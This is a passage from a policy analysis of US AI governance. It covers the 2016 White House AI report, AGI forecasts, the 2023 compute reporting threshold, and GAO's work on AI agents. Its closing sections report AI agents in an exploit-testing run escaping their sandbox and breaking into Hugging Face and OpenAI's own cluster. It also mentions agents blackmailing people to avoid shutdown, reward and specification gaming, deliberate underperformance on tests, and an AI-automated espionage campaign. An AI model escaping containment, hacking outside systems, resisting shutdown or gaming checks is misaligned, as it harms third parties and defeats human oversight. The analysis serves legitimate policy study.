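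People who disagreed about the danger could each find something to support in the argument. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, reprinted some of the public comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted the government to fund research on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems appeared. MIRI called the council's report "very promising".

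The council's reasoning has held up well for technical safety research. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that games its reward by switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess. Ten years later, METR found the same kind of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable system, so a researcher who studied the problem in 2016 for household robots was also preparing for general-purpose AI. Secure computers and engineers who know how to test unpredictable software are also useful however quickly AI advances.

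The reasoning works less well for measures that do little about present harms, such as emergency powers to shut down a dangerous system or an agreement between governments to limit one. Whether these can wait depends on how soon the danger arrives. With decades of warning, a late response prevents almost as much of the loss as an early one. In the decision rule from the previous section, e′ is then close to e, and waiting is the better choice at almost any probability of disaster. A government with 20 years could complete five average federal rules one after another, but one with a year or two has far fewer options.

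As general AI gets closer, the best policy therefore depends more on whether the fear is justified. President Obama relied on the same assumption when he told *Wired* that, if general intelligence took three or five decades to develop, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out".

### The recommendation to watch for milestones

The council recommended monitoring AI progress in case its estimate of when general-purpose AI would arrive was wrong. In Recommendation 10, it told its AI subcommittee to follow developments, update a list of milestones and report regularly to senior officials. In Recommendation 11, it called on the government to monitor progress in other countries. In Recommendation 12, it asked industry to keep the government informed of its general progress, including how likely it was to reach a milestone soon.

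Researchers at the workshops gave three kinds of answers when officials asked what might signal the approach of general AI. Some would look for a single system that handles broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person. Others expected a single method to replace many separate ones. A third group pointed to particular technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to new ones. The council imagined a model that, after learning to translate English into Spanish, can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

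Large language models have since passed the translation and poetry test, and the same basic method now produces computer code and mathematical proofs. A subcommittee that kept the list current would probably have had to report major progress on transfer learning and unified methods by 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The housework robot is further behind, and GAO still treated general-purpose robots as a technology on the horizon in April 2026.

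The White House quickly carried out a different recommendation, for a follow-up study of jobs, by publishing *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) that December. It is harder to establish what became of the monitoring, because the council asked the subcommittee only to "consider" reporting to the public. Officials could have received briefings for years without leaving a public record. The recommendations were also not binding, and a new president took office three months after the report.

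Later governments took up parts of the idea. Congress included progress toward AGI among the National AI Advisory Committee's topics. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, came closest to Recommendation 12 by requiring some companies to report on their largest models. CAISI now tests models, but only with the developers' consent.

The council warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. That has happened, and it affects surveys as well as inspections. AI Impacts finds its survey respondents through conference and journal papers, and its researchers think people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less there, as Portfolio reports.

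### How general AI systems have become

Nobody can check the 20-year forecast until 2036, but the council's main reason for it is much weaker now because a single model can perform many of the tasks that once required separate narrow systems.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before.

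The index has no natural zero, so a score of 167 does not mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. As with METR's time horizon, a model may also improve greatly on the tests while remaining poor at work with vague goals or slow feedback.

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test generality more directly. In the original version, a system sees a few examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and has to work out the rule. The best models now solve about 98 percent of these puzzles. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The highest score by a leading model at the time was 0.5 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

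On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 62.7 percent result is the better basis for comparing companies. The gap between the two scores shows how much measured "general" ability can depend on the software around a model. Developers may also have made their models better at this kind of puzzle without improving them as much at other tasks. The foundation has said it does not claim Astra is AGI.

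Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. In 2025, for example, he expected AI to solve 32 percent of the difficult problems in the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. It had reached 94 percent by September. Predictions of economic effects were more accurate, since he and most others had expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Todd is a commentator who chose which forecasts to examine, including several of his own, so his comparison is informative but not systematic.

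### Current forecasts of AGI

The 2016 report recommended surveying experts repeatedly to detect changes in their judgment. AI Impacts has since run four rounds, and the median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Its researchers collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. They sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from about 10 percent and analyzed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio.

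The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions from anyone. The AI Futures Project builds its own model of AI progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI could take over a company's software engineering, which they regard as a step toward more general systems.

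| Forecaster and date | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
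| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |

The institute's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. If it does, the experts see a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20, 40 and 60 percent, so the experts reach even odds only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. Since even this cautious panel gives AGI up to a 20 percent chance by 2039, the 2016 report's "very unlikely" looks somewhat overconfident by the panel's standard and far too confident by that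 of Metaculus.

Kokotajlo brought his date forward from late 2029 within three months. He and his colleagues mostly cite faster growth in METR's time horizon, and he lowered his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also judged that full automation of coding would require an 80 percent time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that judgment alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

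Several forecasts have moved earlier since September. In October Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had estimated five to ten years. He has acknowledged that he sometimes uses urgent language to get governments and economists to take the subject seriously, so his dates may not be pure forecasts. Kokotajlo and several other forecasters became more alarmed in November, as described earlier.

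### How much the definitions explain

Some of these forecasts differ because they are about different events. An AI company could automate its programming long before AI outperforms lawyers, doctors and managers. The later Metaculus question also involves robotics, which has progressed more slowly than software. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities. The test he has proposed for it is unusually hard, because a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself.

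Definitions cannot explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a later date than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and may cost up to five times as much as a person. AI Impacts asked about every task and required machines to be cheaper than people. Its standard is harder to meet in most respects, yet its respondents expected machines to meet it eight years sooner, or about fifteen years sooner without the institute's condition. They also answered sixteen months earlier, before much of the recent progress. The institute's requirement that most panelists agree could add a delay, but probably not one of fifteen years.

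AI Impacts' survey contains a similar puzzle. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the survey's median dates for the two events are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, although differences in definition and wording may contribute.

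*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found a 69-year gap in the 2023 round and suggests that full automation takes longer because businesses also have to deploy the technology. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account of that round, says the question was about when occupations become automatable, which can happen before any business replaces a worker. It seems more likely that many respondents had no settled forecast, and that words such as "task" and "occupation" made them think of different things.

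Sarma and colleagues, who work at the research organization RAND, also report that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They conclude that definitions account for much of the disagreement but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, which the researchers then checked and revised.)

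Forecasts also depend on who is asked. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025. Those in universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those in leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have careers and often money at stake in rapid progress. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few company researchers, so its median forecast may be later than a more balanced sample would give.

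A forecast without a definition is almost impossible to score. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" but did not define the term, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Even a definition may not be enough. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Twenty-two percent said such a system already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey is small, but it suggests that experts may disagree about when AGI arrived even after it has.

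### The skeptics' case

AI pioneer Yann LeCun says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. In early 2025, 76 percent of 475 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Their reasons included diminishing returns from better hardware and a shortage of good training data.

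Hassabis expects AGI soon but sees some serious gaps in current models. Tom's Guide reports that they do not update their underlying knowledge from new experiences and can lose track of information during long tasks. They also still make basic logical mistakes, even though they can solve difficult mathematical problems.

Skeptics have done poorly on some specific predictions. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Formal validation could take years, so the claim may still fail. But Todd notes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected an achievement of this kind around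 2054.

The 2025 survey about scaling has also become harder to interpret because "current approaches" keep changing. Besides using larger models and more text, developers now train models by trial and error, let them reason for longer before answering and give them tools. Todd argues that all of these methods have continued to work. LeCun could therefore be right that language models alone are not enough, and the missing parts could still arrive within a few years.

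In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent of researchers said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 percent must have given both answers, so some researchers evidently expect the breakthrough soon. The need for a breakthrough is therefore not enough to support the council's 2016 case for waiting, which also requires the breakthrough to be decades away.

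## The 2023 reporting threshold for very large models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on any AI model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Officials set the requirement because they expected companies to train much larger models soon and thought some of those might have dangerous abilities that existing models lacked.

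### What companies had to report

The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, and works in a wide range of contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

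- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception

A model with these abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

A company can count parameters before training starts, but it can only guess whether the finished model will help a novice make a weapon. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, three provisional limits applied:

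- for models in general, more than 10²⁶ operations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10²³ operations
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with all machines in one data center and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second

Officials gave no reason in the order for setting the biological limit a thousand times lower than the general one. Heim and Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that specialized biology tools do need less computing power than general-purpose models, roughly a hundredth as much. They were unsure whether a compute limit makes sense for such tools, because data quality matters more for them and many more organizations can afford to train them. By July 2024, one model had probably crossed the biological limit, but no developer had officially reported crossing the general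 one.

The cluster threshold covered organizations that could train a very large model, whether or not they had announced one. A cluster at the threshold needs just under 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, or about a month at 40 percent of that speed.

Companies with models above the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate searches for dangerous behavior. The order did not require companies to run these tests, and it did not allow the government to block a release. But as Heim and Koessler point out, a company with no tests to report would have looked irresponsible.

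### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

Congress had not given any agency the power to demand such reports from AI developers in particular, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. That law lets the president collect information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defense.

The Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know whether advanced models are available, reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. This reasoning fits questions about supply and cybersecurity well, but it is a weaker justification for a permanent system to monitor dangerous abilities in commercial products, which seems to have been the order's main purpose.

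The department sent a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024, less than three months after the order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a permanent rule until September 11, 2024. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on relevant activities, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

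The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits, and that all new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which would cost $1 million even at $200 an hour. The bureau left the 10²⁶ limit alone but proposed changing the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data center.

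The rule never took effect. It was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The survey shows that an agency can collect information quickly if it already has the legal power. Writing a permanent rule took so long that the forecast behind it was never tested.

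### How to count the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10¹³) therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. A model with a tenth of the parameters would need ten times as much text to reach that number. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total.

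An outsider can also estimate compute from hardware. Nvidia's A100 chip, at full speed, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so roughly 10,000 of these chips would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting newer chips for a training run of this size would cost about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

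### Why officials used compute

Compute was an attractive basis for the threshold mainly because developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the total before they start. A government can therefore ask for stronger security during training, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test.

Compute is also fairly hard to hide or manipulate. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A developer could avoid regulation by making a model do badly on a test, but using less compute with the same methods makes the model actually weaker. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs.

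Training compute is only indirectly linked to danger. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between training compute and a model's average prediction error. Lower error usually brings better performance on useful tasks, and better performance usually makes misuse or failure more serious. None of these three links is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law article that supports such thresholds, acknowledges that performance sometimes jumps unexpectedly as compute grows.

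A compute threshold may give the government enough early warning because new dangers usually appear first in the models with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this case, noting that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. On this view, it matters little if smaller models later gain the same abilities, because officials will already know what to look for. This is a reasonable defense of a reporting duty, but it would not justify relying on the threshold to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

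### How the threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, for example through better data and training methods. Estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies these two rates, and one in between, to a capability that required 10²⁶ operations in October 2023.

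| Yearly improvement | Compute needed in October 2024 | Compute needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

At the fastest rate, a single A100 chip could now do in two and a half weeks what would have taken 10,000 of them a year in 2023. Nobody has demonstrated anything close to that for a leading general-purpose model, so a rate of 60 probably applies only to some tasks or short periods. The estimates also differ because researchers disagree about which performance test to use and whether to run it before or after a developer has refined the model.

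Even at the slowest rate, a threefold efficiency gain each year, officials would have to lower the limit about tenfold every two years to keep covering models with the same capabilities. The average federal rule in GAO's study took four years, long enough for an 81-fold gain. Hardware also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At these two rates, matching a $70 million training run would cost only about $1 million three years later.

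Other trends are reasons to raise the limit. The compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. If that continued, a limit meant to stay just above the largest models would have had to rise 64-fold in three years, to 6.4 × 10²⁷. A limit meant to track a constant level of capability would have had to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴. The first limit would now be about 1,700 times the second. The order directed the Commerce Department to update its conditions "as needed" but did not make clear whether updates should track the largest models or a constant level of capability.

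If officials leave the threshold unchanged, it will cover more and more models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. These counts are uncertain because outsiders must estimate the compute of many models. But a rule written before any such models existed could soon cover dozens, including some that are no longer among the most capable.

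### Gains that training compute misses

Developers can now make a model much more capable without a larger training run. They can let the model reason for longer when someone uses it, or have it generate many answers and select the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this can change how risky a model is without adding any training compute. Another method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs. The smaller model can then gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

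*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to build a model with leading capabilities below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further for particular tasks), reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when running the model.

Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times, although fine-tuning usually uses only about 1 percent of the main run's compute. If the factor is 20, an improved model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations can match an unimproved one trained with 10²⁶. They suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for such improvements in the future.

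They nevertheless recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training used little compute, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. That advice has held up poorly. Within months of their paper, OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The Commerce Department's proposal would have handled this change better, because its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

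OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable, but Epoch AI estimated that it had taken less compute to train. Epoch thought OpenAI could make faster progress by applying more reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by training a larger one. It also expected compute to grow again in later models, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception. Even so, GPT-5 weakens the argument that the most dangerous new abilities will always appear first in the model trained with the most compute.

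### Is a crude measure good enough?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that neither the White House nor the European Union had justified its threshold. She also thought the lack of precise rules for counting compute would invite companies to exploit loopholes.

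Much of her evidence consists of small models that beat larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The example shows that better data and methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, but not that they can outweigh a hundredfold one. Both models are also far below the 10²⁶ threshold.

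Her objection to the number itself is stronger. A limit just above existing models is convenient because no company has to change anything on the day it takes effect, but that is not evidence that danger begins there. The Commerce Department answered part of her complaint about counting by specifying, for instance, that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations. It did not specify in its proposal whether a distilled model's total includes the computing a larger model used to generate the training data. The EU's AI Act is clearer, since one of its recitals counts the generation of synthetic data.

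Heim and Koessler reply that compute should only be a first filter. A company above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They want regulators to let companies drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They also agree with Hooker that many harms, such as biased hiring software, have little to do with training compute and need other rules.

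The two sides therefore disagree more about how accurate a threshold needs to be than about how accurate compute is. The accuracy needed depends on what happens to a company that crosses the threshold. Compute is a good enough basis if the company only has to file a quarterly report, because wrongly including a harmless model then does little harm. If crossing the threshold leads to a ban or an expensive license, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market, so compute is a poor basis for a ban.

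Missing a dangerous model is the opposite mistake and the more serious weakness of a reporting rule. It becomes more likely every year the threshold stays the same. Hooker also shares the concern that work on future risks takes scarce government staff away from present harms.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

Capability tests come closer to measuring what officials care about. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security calls for a classified process to test AI systems' cyber capabilities and decide which are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies and can give the government access to it, but the arrangement is voluntary.

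Officials can revise a test without rewriting a regulation, and the test can cover small but capable models that were cheap to train. However, outsiders cannot check a classified threshold, and a test of cyber skills provides little evidence about biological weapons risks. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also difficult, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

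A threshold could instead apply to the size of the developer, measured by revenue or research spending. This would be easy to administer and would not become outdated as training became more efficient. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous distilled model and cover a large company even if its models were harmless. A threshold based on the number of users would have a similar drawback, and that number is unknown before release.

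A fourth option is to keep compute as the measure but let the limit change. Hooker proposes a limit that automatically follows a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. The AI company Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, also favors limits that change over time, along with clearer rules for counting operations. With an automatic limit, officials don't have to write a new rule for each change. But a percentile always selects the same share of models, even if all are harmless or most are dangerous.

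Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust even an automatic limit, and suggest reviewing it at least every couple of months. The 2023 order already included a duty to revise the threshold, but the Commerce Department kept the 10²⁶ figure until the order was revoked. Such a duty probably needs a deadline and a stated purpose to have much effect. Revisions will also have to come faster if AI starts to speed up AI research.

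### Where the number survives

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

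The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose one, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. None of the compute thresholds compared in *Beyond Training* imposes duties based on the computing a model uses after training.

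## GAO's 2025 report on AI agents and the incidents of 2026

Training compute is a poor measure of the risk from an AI agent, because that risk also depends on the tools people give it, how long it runs and how many copies run at once. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (September 2025) gave Congress a two-page account of AI agents and the problems they might cause. Ten months later, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it.

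### What GAO told Congress

GAO found no universally agreed definition of an AI agent. It described agents as systems that can make and adjust plans when the user has not spelled out every action. They collect data from their surroundings, work out what to do next, and do it. A customer service chatbot can tell a buyer where an order is, while an agent could also use other software to process a return. GAO's description covers both self-driving cars and agents that write code.

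GAO cited a study in which the best agent completed only about 30 percent of software development tasks on its own. It also cited one organization's forecast that agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. GAO named neither source and gave no rate of improvement, so readers could not tell how long the 30 percent figure would hold. By February 2026, the best model METR had measured had a time horizon of about twelve hours.

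A 30 percent success rate is poor for an employer but may be good enough for an attacker, who can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97 percent. Agents' low average performance was therefore weak evidence that they were not yet dangerous.

GAO listed four challenges. Agents might misread a user's goal or pursue it unethically, and it mentioned a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Criminals might use agents for cyberattacks or disinformation. Many existing evaluation methods were unsuitable because they ignored how agents interact with other systems. Agents might also displace workers, although research on this was limited. GAO then put three questions to policymakers:

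- How should they evaluate an agent's performance before anyone puts it to use?
- What monitoring and oversight would show whether agents work as expected and reveal unintended consequences?
- What do agents mean for the workforce, including possible job losses?

GAO did not recommend answers or estimate when the problems would become serious. The paper is not an audit, and GAO notes that it may revise the text as the technology advances.

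### Two federal follow-ups in early 2026

Misuse was the first problem to appear. In mid-September 2025, days after GAO published its paper, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation against about 30 organizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026). People reportedly made only strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the theft of data. In cases that Anthropic had described a month earlier, people still directed the operations.

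These figures come from Anthropic, and CRS noted that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as the company reported. CRS asked whether Congress should make companies' voluntary testing partnerships with CAISI mandatory, and whether commercial agents need restrictions or testing requirements. It also quoted a Pentagon information center as saying it knew of no official government guidance or policy specifically on agentic AI. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats expired on January 30, 2026, four days before CRS updated the brief.

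CAISI instead treated agents as systems that need protection and may themselves misbehave. On January 8, it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with comments due by March 9. The request defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools to act with. It explicitly excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which was the main subject of the CRS brief.

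CAISI was interested in three kinds of risk: hostile data that manipulates a model, hidden flaws planted in it, and harmful behavior by a model that nobody has tampered with. Its example of the last was "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose. The incident at OpenAI six months later fit this description well.

NIST anticipated scale less well in its request. It marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time, but left out the questions about risks specific to groups of agents and about agents' interactions with outside people and systems, both of which turned out to be central in July.

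In May, NIST published an overview of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Commenters thought the basic principles of cybersecurity still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards. The overview set no standard, so companies had no new federal requirements to follow when the summer's tests began.

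### Why autonomy changes the policy problem

A chatbot's bad advice usually does no damage until a person acts on it, and that person may notice the mistake first. An agent acts on its own output, often many times in a row. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and nobody corrects its errors, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake over 1,000 steps. At 99.999 percent reliability, the chance falls to 1 percent. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that Princeton researchers, in their reply to CAISI, argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability within this range, which current agents do not reach.

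The calculation treats mistakes as independent, and real agents sometimes catch their own. But a mistake about what the task permits can spoil every later step, because the agent keeps building on it.

Giving an agent access to outside systems makes its errors harder to reverse. A user can delete a bad paragraph, but nobody can reliably recall a stolen password or a file that strangers have downloaded. CAISI therefore asked how well developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions. Outside access also puts people who never chose to use the agent at risk.

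Running many agents at once turns rare failures into regular ones. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a company that starts 100,000 runs a day should expect ten serious failures daily. The agents may also influence one another, so testing one alone provides little information about what hundreds will do if they can exchange messages. This is a version of GAO's complaint about evaluation methods.

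Companies could require a person to approve every important action, but agents are useful largely because they can act without approval. As agents get faster, reviewers have to rely on samples, automatic alerts or other AI systems. An alert helps only if someone has the authority to stop the agents and knows when to do so.

Finally, an agent's autonomy makes it unclear who is liable for the harm it causes. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorization. If an agent breaks into a computer while pursuing a lawful task, there may be no person who intended it. A victim could still sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide what the model's developer, the operator and the company that built the surrounding software should each have foreseen. Federal incident rules have a related gap. The Technology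 Policy Institute reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that existing definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

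The agents escaped the test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an experimental model that the company never meant to release. Agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

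From July 13 to 19, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

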